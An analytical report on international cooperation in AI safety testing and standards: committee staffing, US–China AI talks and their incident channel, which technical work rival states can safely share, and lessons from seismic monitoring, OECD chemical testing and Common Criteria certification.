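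Few of these people can treat the standards as their main job. Standards bodies don't normally pay committee experts. Their employers cover their time and travel, although European Commission grants can pay for some missing expertise. If each of the 300 experts gave half a day a week, together they would do the work of 30 full-time staff, less than a third the size of the technical staff at Britain's institute. They would also have to divide that time among many documents.

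This arrangement favours organisations that can spare people. A large software company can let an engineer spend working hours on a draft that will affect its products, while a trade union may need one person to follow several committees. ETUC, which runs the newsletter on the committee's work, reported that none of the newsletter's contributors could attend the October 2025 Sydney meeting of SC 42, the worldwide AI committee, so they had to rely on the meeting documents.

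Counting members is therefore a poor way to settle who dominates JTC 21. The committee's survey found companies in the minority, but they could still dominate, as Corporate Europe Observatory suspects, if their employees had more hours to spend on the drafts. Figures on who wrote the text and who attended the working groups would be more informative than a list of members.

The standards bodies have tried to concentrate the experts' time. On 30 September 2025 the technical board that oversees JTC 21 postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's order until the committee had dealt with the public comments on the standards the Commission ordered. The small drafting groups that followed in October consisted of what ETUC calls "already active experts", so they added no people. Some of the busiest members had to concentrate on fewer texts. After other experts objected, the committee's chair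 took their concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures.

The workload was uneven too. In November 2025 the working group on quality and risk management had two drafts on its list, while the group on datasets and bias had seven, although ISO and IEC were leading four of those. The quality and risk management group agreed unanimously on its quality management draft on 14 October. Its shorter list may have helped, but quality management also had more established practice to build on than datasets and bias did.

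### What a small institute can still do

Most institutes will never have £66 million a year. France's institute, INESIA, addressed this problem in its paper for the Network, *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should first work out which decision the test will inform, who will make it and which results would change what happens next. They should then use light tests to find out whether a deeper one is worthwhile, and state the limits of their work when they report it.

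Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether clinics may use a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Kiswahili, and it asks an institute with three evaluators for advice. A broad benchmark of scientific knowledge would take time and probably wouldn't affect the decision. The evaluators could instead write 20 typical questions, have a nurse who speaks Kiswahili read the chatbot's answers, and stop testing if several are dangerous.

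Such a light test will almost certainly find a common fault but can easily miss a rare one. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a share *p* of questions, and the questions are independent, the chance that 20 questions reveal no problem is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That is about 1% if one answer in five is dangerous, and about 67% if one in 50 is. The evaluators could therefore reject a bad chatbot after an afternoon's work, but they would need a much larger test before telling the ministry that a chatbot was safe.

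France's contributions show how an institute can be useful without leading. In the February 2025 exercise, it supplied its own cybersecurity benchmark and analysed the French results. In July, with about six authors, it wrote new tasks, ran variations of the tests and tried a different set of instructions for the judge model. Focused work like testing those instructions doesn't require a large team, especially as Britain and Singapore give away their testing software.

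If each institute in the Network follows this advice and tests only what its own government needs to know for a decision, though, the results will be harder to compare. Ministries may also ask about familiar problems, so an institute that tests only to inform their decisions could miss a danger that no minister has thought of yet. Larger institutes have more room for exploratory work to look for such dangers.

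### Does more staff mean more output?

Having more staff helps most clearly when a result is urgent. According to The New York Times, Britain's institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. An institute with three evaluators could not have done this. Early access helped, but so did a team that could drop other work and had already built the simulated network for the test.

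Staffing only weakly affects whether written guidance gets finished. Writing down good practice takes a few people who know the subject and have time to write, and extra staff add little. The Network's guide, for example, was based on an American draft, and the EU and the United States needed only six experts for the second edition of their list of AI terms.

Larger groups were slower across different kinds of body. About 13 people drafted the EU's Code of Practice much faster than the hundreds of experts on the JTC 21 committee finished their first standard, but the committee's consensus rules and early start explain the difference better than its size does.

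Keeping the same staff seems to matter more than having a large staff. Singapore had about 12 authors on the reports of both 2025 exercises, and it later applied what it had learned to tests with South Korea. The Global Partnership on AI, which produced little, kept losing staff. CAISI had enough people for more than 40 evaluations, yet it stopped publishing in the year it lost two directors.

Extra people were most likely to have made a difference to JTC 21's drafts on datasets and bias, since the datasets group was asking for contributors. But the committee already had hundreds of members, so another hundred volunteers with an hour to spare would probably have produced more comments to answer. A few specialists paid to spend several months writing the drafts would have been more useful.

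## Can rival states do technical work together?

American and Chinese experts have written AI standards together since 2018 in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, and people in both countries use those standards. Their governments have met to discuss AI much less often, and as of early December 2026 their talks seem to have produced no public technical document. The experts have the easier job because they mostly write down methods that both sides already know. That also helps explain why their standards contain so little about the most capable models.

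### How SC 42 agrees on a text

SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. The American standards body ANSI provides its secretariat, and a Chinese expert leads its working group on computational methods. Many of its experts work for companies, so the committee can carry on when the two governments aren't talking. Under the rules that ISO and IEC share, a new standard goes through six stages:

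1. *Proposal.* Members vote on whether to start the project, usually over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and at least five must promise to send experts.
2. *Working draft.* A working group writes the text.
3. *Committee draft.* Members have at least eight weeks to comment. The group revises the text until the committee reaches consensus.
4. *Enquiry.* All national bodies can vote on the draft and comment on it for 12 weeks.
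5. *Final vote.* Members vote yes or no over eight weeks. They can skip this stage if the draft passed the enquiry without needing technical changes.
6. *Publication.* ISO and IEC edit and publish the standard.

To pass the enquiry or the final vote, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. Abstentions don't count. If 32 participating countries vote, the draft passes with eight votes against it but fails with nine, so the United States or China would need eight allies to block it. Either country can still slow the work earlier, when the committee has to resolve substantial objections.

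Committees normally aim to publish a standard 18, 24 or 36 months after approving the proposal. SC 42's basic standard on AI terms was on the committee's programme from the start and took 51 months. It came out four months before ChatGPT, and the committee then had to start an amendment on generative AI.

| Document | Published | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | March 2021 | Ways to assess the robustness of neural networks |
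| ISO/IEC 22989 | July 2022 | Terms and concepts |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | October 2022 | Measuring how well classifiers perform |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | Guidance on managing risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Management systems for AI |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | Assessing an AI system's impact |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | July 2025 | Requirements for bodies that audit against 42001 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | 2025 | Overview of testing AI systems |

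The last three came out during a gap of more than two years in official US–China talks on AI.

### Who uses the standards, and for what?

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known of these documents. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and check regularly whether its procedures work. An outside auditor can certify the organisation. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024, and Colorado's legislators named it in an AI law that year as one of the frameworks a company could rely on in its defence. The standard is therefore on the top step of the output ladder, with documented users in both rival countries.

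An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows how a company manages its work, but very little about what a particular model can do. Anthropic received its certificate 15 months before it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The auditors would have looked for a process for assessing risks, but the standard included no hacking test and set no score at which the company had to hold a model back.

SC 42's document on classifiers would help someone measure how often a program mistakes a healthy scan for a diseased one, and its document on robustness covers how a network's output changes when its input does. The committee has also started work on red-teaming. But none of the documents in the table explains how to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how good its safeguards would have to be.

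Part of the reason is that a standards committee needs knowledge its members already share. Chinese and American engineers have used the same measures of accuracy for decades. But the most sensitive tests of advanced models are new, change quickly and belong to a few companies and government offices. An American expert who knew how to run such a test might not be free to explain it to the committee.

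NIST has tried to speed up the drafting of standards with its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025 with testing and the documentation of models and datasets. NIST's staff collect comments from companies and researchers, write as complete a text as they can, and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. The body's members can change or reject it.

A finished first draft doesn't shorten the minimum periods for votes and comments, which add up to 40 weeks (12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the enquiry and eight for the final vote), or about nine months. On a 36-month project, it could save much of the remaining 27 months if the other countries largely accept it. They may not if they think it favours American companies. The Network accepted an American draft as the basis for its guide, but its members are mostly US allies, and China isn't a member.

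### From Geneva to Shenzhen

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping promised in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai, officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed AI risks and global governance. The two sides issued no joint statement.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the United States and China went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its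 kind under Trump.

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The American side kept its controls on chip exports out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent also said that a framework for the dialogue was now in writing, according to a report by the news agency Kyodo cited in *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026). Neither government appears to have published the framework.

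Xi's visit to Washington ended that week with an agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, which the two governments described in separate statements. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the next round would be in November, while the White House said "by November". The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but Xinhua's report still called it artificial intelligence.

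In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went further than either statement. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would be the most technical result of the talks so far, but he gave no names, dates or list of methods.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better coordination against AI's security risks and wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) nevertheless reported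 that the two agreed on "minimum guardrails", without saying what they were.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article mentions no written agreement.

The table separates the two accounts from anything the governments have signed.

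| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Public signed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Next meeting by November | Next round in November | None known |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed | None known |
| Best practices for testing models | Bessent expected an exchange | No known statement | None known |
| Military use | Humans involved in any military decision | AI always under human control | None known |

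The September statements mention only one document to be signed, and it is not about AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Nobody seems to have announced a technical working group on AI. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but there is no public record of a separate session of experts in November. The next known date is mid-December, when Trump and Xi, rather than technical experts, are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

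### What the incident channel still needs

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, and it could be useful even if they agree on nothing else. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that cyber incidents involving AI could easily look like deliberate escalation. Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company broke into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack by the US government. An early message from Washington through the channel might help them decide, if they believed it.

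But somebody has to decide when to send that message. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They may have settled these points in private, since a crisis channel doesn't need published rules. If they haven't, an official who isn't sure whether an incident counts has good reason to wait, which would defeat the channel's purpose.

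Keeping chips out of the September talks was probably sensible. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres, but the leaders still met. Their meeting shows that the two governments can discuss accidents while competing over computing power. It is little evidence that they will continue to keep the two issues separate, especially as Bessent still described some Chinese models as "dangerous" and wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

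### Which technical work is safe to share?

Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would require each government to decide what it can safely teach a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, offer a way to decide. They ask whether working together on a subject could:

- advance the most capable AI systems in general;
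- help the rival catch up or get ahead;
- expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid;
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these four questions to four areas of research and judge two of them less challenging than the others.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about hardware or security systems, and a partner could build in a way to cheat | Less challenging |
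| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries could push rules that favour their own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to build harmful systems | More challenging |
| Evaluations | A joint test of a model's hacking ability | Testers could reveal dangerous techniques or national secrets | More challenging |

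Bucknall and colleagues judge verification favourably because it usually confirms a claim that both sides already know about. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verifier only has to check whether that is true. An evaluator who tries to work out what data the developer used, without starting from such a claim, could uncover something new. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed observation flights over their territory but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To address the danger of hidden backdoors, they suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

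Protocols are safer still in one respect, because the people who write them don't need access to an AI system. SC 42's experts, for example, have published standards for years without either government treating the work as a leak. Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests. They cite Chinese actors who helped shape telecommunications standards and then benefited when China applied them to foreign companies. But they consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

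The incident channel also fits here. The two governments would need a common definition of an incident, a threshold for reporting one, and a list of what to report to whom. They could write all of this without showing each other a model.

### Can a test help to build what it measures?

Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons for caution about testing, even though a test measures a model without improving it. One is capability elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A method that helps an evaluator find a dangerous ability can also help a developer use it. For example, evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the same idea into their products.

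The other reason is that engineers can use a good test to improve the capability it measures. A laboratory that wants a model to plan cyberattacks, for example, could use a foreign institute's reliable test to find out which version of its model does this best. If it had the full set of questions and answers, it could even train the model on them.

This is a strong argument against handing over secret tests, but a weak one against discussing methods that are already public. Chinese developers can download the Network's guide, which includes advice on tuning prompts, and use Inspect, Britain's free testing software. If an American official refused to discuss these at a meeting, Chinese developers would still have access to them.

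Leaving a rival with poor tests can also harm other countries. If a Chinese company can't tell that its new agent can break into foreign computers, the owners of those computers will be worse off. The United States accepted a similar argument about nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

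The subject of a test therefore seems to matter more than whether it is classed as "evaluations" or "best practices". American and Chinese testers could safely compare how they check a judge model or record their settings. They could also test whether models give false answers in Mandarin and English, where each side has knowledge the other needs. Neither side should share test questions about how to make a virus more contagious. Bucknall and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating on less sensitive evaluations.

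The analysis deliberately covers only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits in each area for later work. This limits its use in the current talks, since a subject may be safe to discuss only because it is unimportant. Research on verification will have few users until governments agree on something to verify, and Trump's opposition to regulation makes an early agreement on limits unlikely.

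None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese officials might rank the areas differently. They could well consider foreign inspectors in a data centre, even under strict rules on what they may look at, more threatening than a joint test of a model that is already public.

Researchers have cooperated more than their governments have. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers, according to data Bucknall and colleagues cite, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Western and Chinese academics also met privately in Venice, with verification on the agenda. If governments ever created a technical group, it could build on this work.

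### An organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile founded an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier and which will have its headquarters in the city. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 Asian countries among the founders.

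The organisation has a signed agreement, which the US–China dialogue seems to lack, but safety is one of several aims. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), it is supposed to promote international cooperation and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". Chinese officials have also stressed closing the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI. There is no public sign yet of a testing programme, a technical committee or a first report.

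Calling this a failure after less than five months would be unfair. The organisation could help members that have no AI institute, for instance by training evaluators or translating tests. It is less suited to work between rivals, because the United States is not a founder and American companies would have little reason to give a new body in Shanghai access to unreleased models.

### The call from Finland and Norway

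On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a threshold of ability.

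The 22 leaders who signed at launch included those of five of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore), but nobody from the United States or China. By October the supporters came from more than 30 countries, most of them European, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

The three functions differ in difficulty. Both rivals already take part in writing standards at SC 42, so a new body would have to offer something that committee can't, such as faster work on the most capable models. Research on verification is possible, but using the results would require access to data centres, which are mainly in the United States and China. A meeting triggered by a threshold would be the hardest to arrange. Somebody would have to test new models and share the results with other governments, and Bucknall and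 colleagues consider that kind of sharing risky between rivals. Without it, the institution would have to trust a company or its government to report that a model had crossed the threshold.

Komaitis supports the call's demands for testing but doubts that the world needs a single new institution. He prefers many national and regional centres that use common methods, and points to internet security as a model. After the Morris worm, a piece of malicious software, disrupted the early internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams, which then joined a forum to exchange information. A testing centre in Nairobi could notice problems with language or public services that an evaluator in California would miss.

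Komaitis's comparison works better for harm that has already happened than for unreleased models. Any network operator could see an attack on its own computers, whereas a centre in Nairobi can't study a model that exists only on an American company's servers. He recognises this and proposes controlled access for accredited centres. But companies or their governments would still have to grant that access, just as they would for a single institution.

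Other proposals are competing for the same support. On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in a declaration in Paris to test powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, which several European organisations want the EU to back. The EU is also pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. It hopes Trump will be more open to one after his party lost both houses of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss the subject but that it would take time.

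## What do older technical bodies and research on international organisations show?

Governments already cooperate in other fields on the kind of work that Finland and Norway want a new institution to do. One group of scientists designed a system for detecting nuclear tests, one arrangement lets countries rely on each other's chemical safety tests, and a similar arrangement covers the security of IT products. Each has a record of about 20 years or more, compared with nine for SC 42. All three succeeded at least in part, but three statistical studies also cover failures and delays.

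### A seismic network designed before its treaty

Underground nuclear explosions send waves through the earth, as earthquakes do, and seismologists can usually tell the two apart if they have recordings from enough places. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design and test a system for countries to monitor explosions together. Diplomats remained responsible for negotiating any test ban.

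Both sides of the Cold War took part. A report to the Conference on Disarmament from the last years of the Soviet Union lists 32 countries whose experts had presented national research to the group, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan. The group ran three large technical tests:

1. *GSETT-1 (1984).* Stations measured when waves arrived and how strong they were, and sent these figures over the network that weather services use. The test showed that countries could exchange such data routinely, but also that connections were poor in some regions and that a few figures per signal often weren't enough to interpret an event.
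2. *GSETT-2 (full-scale run in 1991).* The experts agreed in 1987 to exchange recordings of the waves as well as measurements. Data centres in four countries processed the material and then had to reconcile their results. This took so much work that the experts redesigned the system around one centre, which would receive recordings directly from the main stations.
3. *GSETT-3 (full operation from 1 January 1995).* The scientists ran the new design continuously. *GSETT 3* (1994), a paper written while they were preparing it, calls the plan "an operationally realistic test".

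By then governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The experts reported on what GSETT-3 meant for the treaty's seismic network on 15 August 1996, less than a month before the UN General Assembly adopted the text. That November, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, the signatories set up a commission to build the monitoring system, and its engineers could start from a working prototype. Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, describes the group's history as the "conceptual development" of the treaty's verification system. That system now has more than 300 stations, according to NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and some of them detect sound waves or sample the air for radioactive material.

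The group's narrow mandate helped, because a Soviet scientist could improve a data format without conceding anything about a ban. Its rules on sharing information also helped, as they specified what each station would send and in what form. The case also suggests that keeping experienced staff helps. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, records that Svein Mykkeltveit became a delegate to the group in 1986 and later led the planning of GSETT-3. Frode Ringdal organised the calibration of the new network from 1999, with specialists from about twenty countries. National institutes employed these people, so the group could keep its expertise without a large secretariat.

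A deadline explains very little, since the group worked for almost 18 years before treaty negotiations began. Politics determined when anyone would need its design, and still limits the result. The monitoring system works, but the treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

The same approach is harder with AI. Seismic waves cross borders, so Norway could record a Soviet explosion without Moscow's permission, but an institute can't test an unreleased model unless somebody gives it access. The physics of earthquakes also stayed the same between 1984 and 1995, whereas an AI test from 2024 would be of little use today. Seismologists already agreed on how to measure time and ground motion, while three AI institutes got different scores for the same model on school maths until they compared their code.

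The group's habit of testing a design and then changing it is easier to copy. The AI institutes did some of this in 2025, but they ran all three of their exercises within eight months and then stopped. The seismologists had years to redesign their system between tests. AI evaluators probably can't wait that long between exercises, but they could repeat the same exercise after fixing the problems it revealed, as Singapore and South Korea did.

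### Chemical tests that count abroad

A company that sells a new chemical in several countries may need to show each regulator that it is safe. Without an agreement, it might have to repeat the same animal tests for each of them. The OECD has dealt with this since 1981 through the Mutual Acceptance of Data system, which works as follows:

1. *Test method.* The laboratory follows an OECD Test Guideline, which sets out how to measure, for example, whether a substance irritates the skin. The OECD regularly updates the guidelines as science and regulators' needs change.
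2. *Laboratory practice.* The laboratory also follows the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. These cover the way it organises a study, keeps records and stores the results, whichever test it runs.
3. *Inspection.* A national authority inspects the laboratory and checks its studies against the original records. Inspectors from other countries periodically review that authority's work.
4. *Acceptance.* Regulators in the other participating countries must accept the data when they assess the chemical. They still draw their own conclusions and can restrict a substance that another country allows.

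The duty to accept other countries' chemical test data comes from legally binding decisions of the OECD's governing council, and countries outside the OECD can join, according to the highlights of OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. Regular contact and peer pressure among members also make sure that they carry out what they have agreed, according to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*.

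The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's chemicals work as a whole saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, although an OECD web page attributes all of that saving to the data system. An earlier estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was around €177 million a year after subtracting the costs of participation and of the OECD secretariat.

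Both figures depend on a guess about what would have happened without the system. The OECD puts the cost of a basic set of tests for a new industrial chemical at €250,000 and assumes that companies would otherwise repeat 30% of industrial chemical testing. For a chemical that needs the full set of new tests, the average saving is therefore €75,000. The true share can't be observed, and if it were 15%, the saving would be half as large. Pesticides have a large effect on the total relative to their number, because testing one active ingredient costs about €21.5 million. Repeating only 1% of that work would cost €215,000. The exact total is uncertain, but it is easy to see why companies want the system to continue.

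The system supports the case for a strong mandate, though an unusual one. It obliges the receiving regulator to accept a test result, which gives the company a reason to pay for a good test. The system also supports the case for permanent staff, because somebody has to update the guidelines and inspect the laboratories.

Private ownership is much less of an obstacle in chemical testing than in AI, even though companies own the chemicals. A manufacturer that needs a regulator's approval hands over its test data because it can't sell the product otherwise, whereas most AI developers need no such approval before releasing a model. The tests would be the harder problem for a similar arrangement in AI. A chemical is the same substance in every country, and toxicologists can state a dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but a model's score depends on how the test is run, and there is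 no accepted unit of dangerousness.

The rules on laboratory practice would be easier to transfer to AI than the test guidelines. An inspector could check whether an AI evaluator kept its transcripts, recorded every setting and separated its practice questions from its final test. Those rules would still be useful after the test became too easy for new models. The Network's guide already recommends much of this, but no inspector checks whether anyone follows it, and no government has to accept the results of those who do.

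### Why countries stopped recognising some security certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, such as firewalls and smart cards. A manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to examine its product, and a national authority issues a certificate. Under a recognition arrangement from 1998, other countries accept that certificate without repeating the evaluation. Members have since revised the arrangement several times, according to atsec's *As You Like It*. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* says that some members issue certificates, while others only recognise them.

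Certificates traditionally carried an "evaluation assurance level" from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. Two firewalls could both have level 4, the highest that the arrangement of 2000 generally covered, even if their manufacturers had claimed different security features and each laboratory had examined only the features claimed. The more demanding parts of the examination also relied on the evaluators' judgement. A buyer who saw the same level on both certificates could easily assume that the firewalls were comparable when they weren't.

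Members discussed the problem in September 2012 and proposed relying on shared profiles. A profile lists the security requirements for one type of product, such as disk encryption, and comes with instructions for testing them. Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* says that manufacturers, laboratories, member countries and academics write the profiles together. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that every country agreed on the shared profiles and expected them to help achieve "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". However, two countries objected to the proposal to recognise other certificates only up to level 2.

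Members ratified the limit in a new arrangement on 8 September 2014, almost two years after the meeting. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, they now recognise product certificates that strictly follow a shared profile. They recognise other certificates only up to level 2, though these can also include checks on how the manufacturer fixes flaws. Certificates issued before the change are still recognised. A country can still carry out a deeper evaluation for its own use, but the others don't have to accept it under this arrangement.

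The members thus gave up some depth to get comparable results. The arrangement is still attracting countries. Cyprus, for example, joined in August 2025 as a member that recognises certificates without issuing them, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Editors were collecting public comments on updated disk encryption profiles until December 2025.

Of the four design features, this case most clearly supports careful rules about information. To rely on another country's certificate, a country has to know which requirements the laboratory tested and how, and has to trust that its own laboratories would have reached a similar result. The case also supports a limited mandate, because members found it easier to agree on testing one type of product than on a general scale of assurance.

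Security evaluation is a closer comparison for AI testing than chemistry or seismology because computer security, like AI safety, has no natural unit of measurement. The Common Criteria show that countries can cooperate without one if they define a narrow test precisely enough. An AI equivalent might test whether a customer-service agent leaks personal data, rather than whether a model is "safe".

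Speed is a bigger problem, because a certificate applies to a particular version of a product, and even ordinary software may change before a laboratory has finished examining it. An AI company can replace a model within months, and its customers may then add tools that change what the model can do. An international profile that took two years to negotiate might describe a kind of agent that nobody uses any more. Private ownership is less of an obstacle to certification than it is in AI, because manufacturers submit their products voluntarily when government buyers ask for a certificate. Governments could create a similar incentive by buying AI systems only from companies that allow outside tests.

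### Freedom on paper and in practice

These cases suggest that expert bodies need independence to do their work, but it would be easy to find others where independent experts produced nothing. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall (2017) tested the idea on 53 international organisations, most of which work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health.

Lall argues that states set up an organisation to pursue a shared goal but are later tempted to use it for their own interests, so it should perform better if its staff can resist such interference. To measure performance, Lall used official evaluations by five governments, including those of Britain and Australia, which rated how well organisations achieved their goals, controlled costs and responded to the people they worked with. Lall measured autonomy on an index from 0 to 6, using financial statements and a survey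 of the organisations. The index covers whether permanent staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the agenda, whether members vote by majority, and how much money comes from sources other than states.

Lall calculated the autonomy index twice for each organisation, once from its actual practice and once from its formal rules. In a regression controlling for staff numbers, age and field offices, each additional point of practical autonomy was associated with a performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.03. For formal autonomy, the increase was 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.02, so it could easily be due to chance. Staff numbers mattered in only one of the 12 main regressions.

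Two UN agencies in Rome, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), illustrate the difference. Both had around 4,000 full-time staff and a mandate to improve food security, and their founders gave both considerable freedom on paper. Yet the WFP was among the best-rated organisations and the FAO among the worst.

| | FAO | WFP |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the main plans in practice | Committees of member states | The organisation's own officials |
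| How members decide | Almost always by consensus, even where the rules call for a vote | Typically by consensus, but often by majority on sensitive matters |
| Administrative costs | About a fifth of spending for most of its history | 7% of spending on average |
| Partners' combined spending | 7 times its own | 82 times its own |

During the Cold War, the World Food Programme (WFP) approved projects in countries allied with the Soviet Union despite American opposition. In most of these cases the United States didn't block consensus, because it expected to lose a majority vote. The WFP also works with charities that lobby governments on its behalf, while more than half of the Food and Agriculture Organization's partnerships are purely symbolic.

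Success may also lead to autonomy rather than result from it. Lall tried to address this by using the technical difficulty of an organisation's work to predict its autonomy, and got similar results. That method works only if technical difficulty affects performance solely through autonomy, which Lall acknowledges is impossible to verify. The main regression also explains only about 22% of the variation in performance.

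Formal rules may matter somewhat more than Lall's summary suggests. Lall reports a correlation of 0.35 between formal and practical autonomy and calls it statistically insignificant, but for 53 organisations the usual test gives a *t* value of about 2.7, which is comfortably significant. A good founding document probably helps staff gain some freedom but can't guarantee it. The University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory why international institutions fail* summarises the message of his later book on the subject as preventing powerful states from "capturing" institutions for narrow ends.

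For AI, the study supports giving a permanent staff the authority to draft and set the agenda. It gives much less support to hiring more staff or relying on an impressive mandate. The comparison fits Bengio's writing team better than the Network, whose members are government offices. Most of the organisations Lall studied also deliver aid or services, and none depends on a few private companies for access to what it studies. Lall found that technical work tends to protect staff from interference because governments struggle to judge it. AI testing is technical, but the upheaval at the American institute suggests that this protection is weak once a technology becomes important to a president.

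### Living, dead and "zombie" organisations

Lall's sample contains organisations that still had enough funding for donors to evaluate them. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) looks at 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, including any that might have stopped working altogether. All 70 aimed at free trade among their members, so Gray could measure their output in the same way.

Gray estimated how much each pair of countries would normally trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a shared language. Gray classed an organisation as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a "zombie" if it was still active but its members traded less. An organisation was dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations listed it as inactive or no longer listed it.

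By this measure, about 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. An organisation can move between categories, so these figures describe the whole period better than they describe any single year. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, was a zombie from 1994 but counted as alive again in 2013, after its members resumed full meetings.

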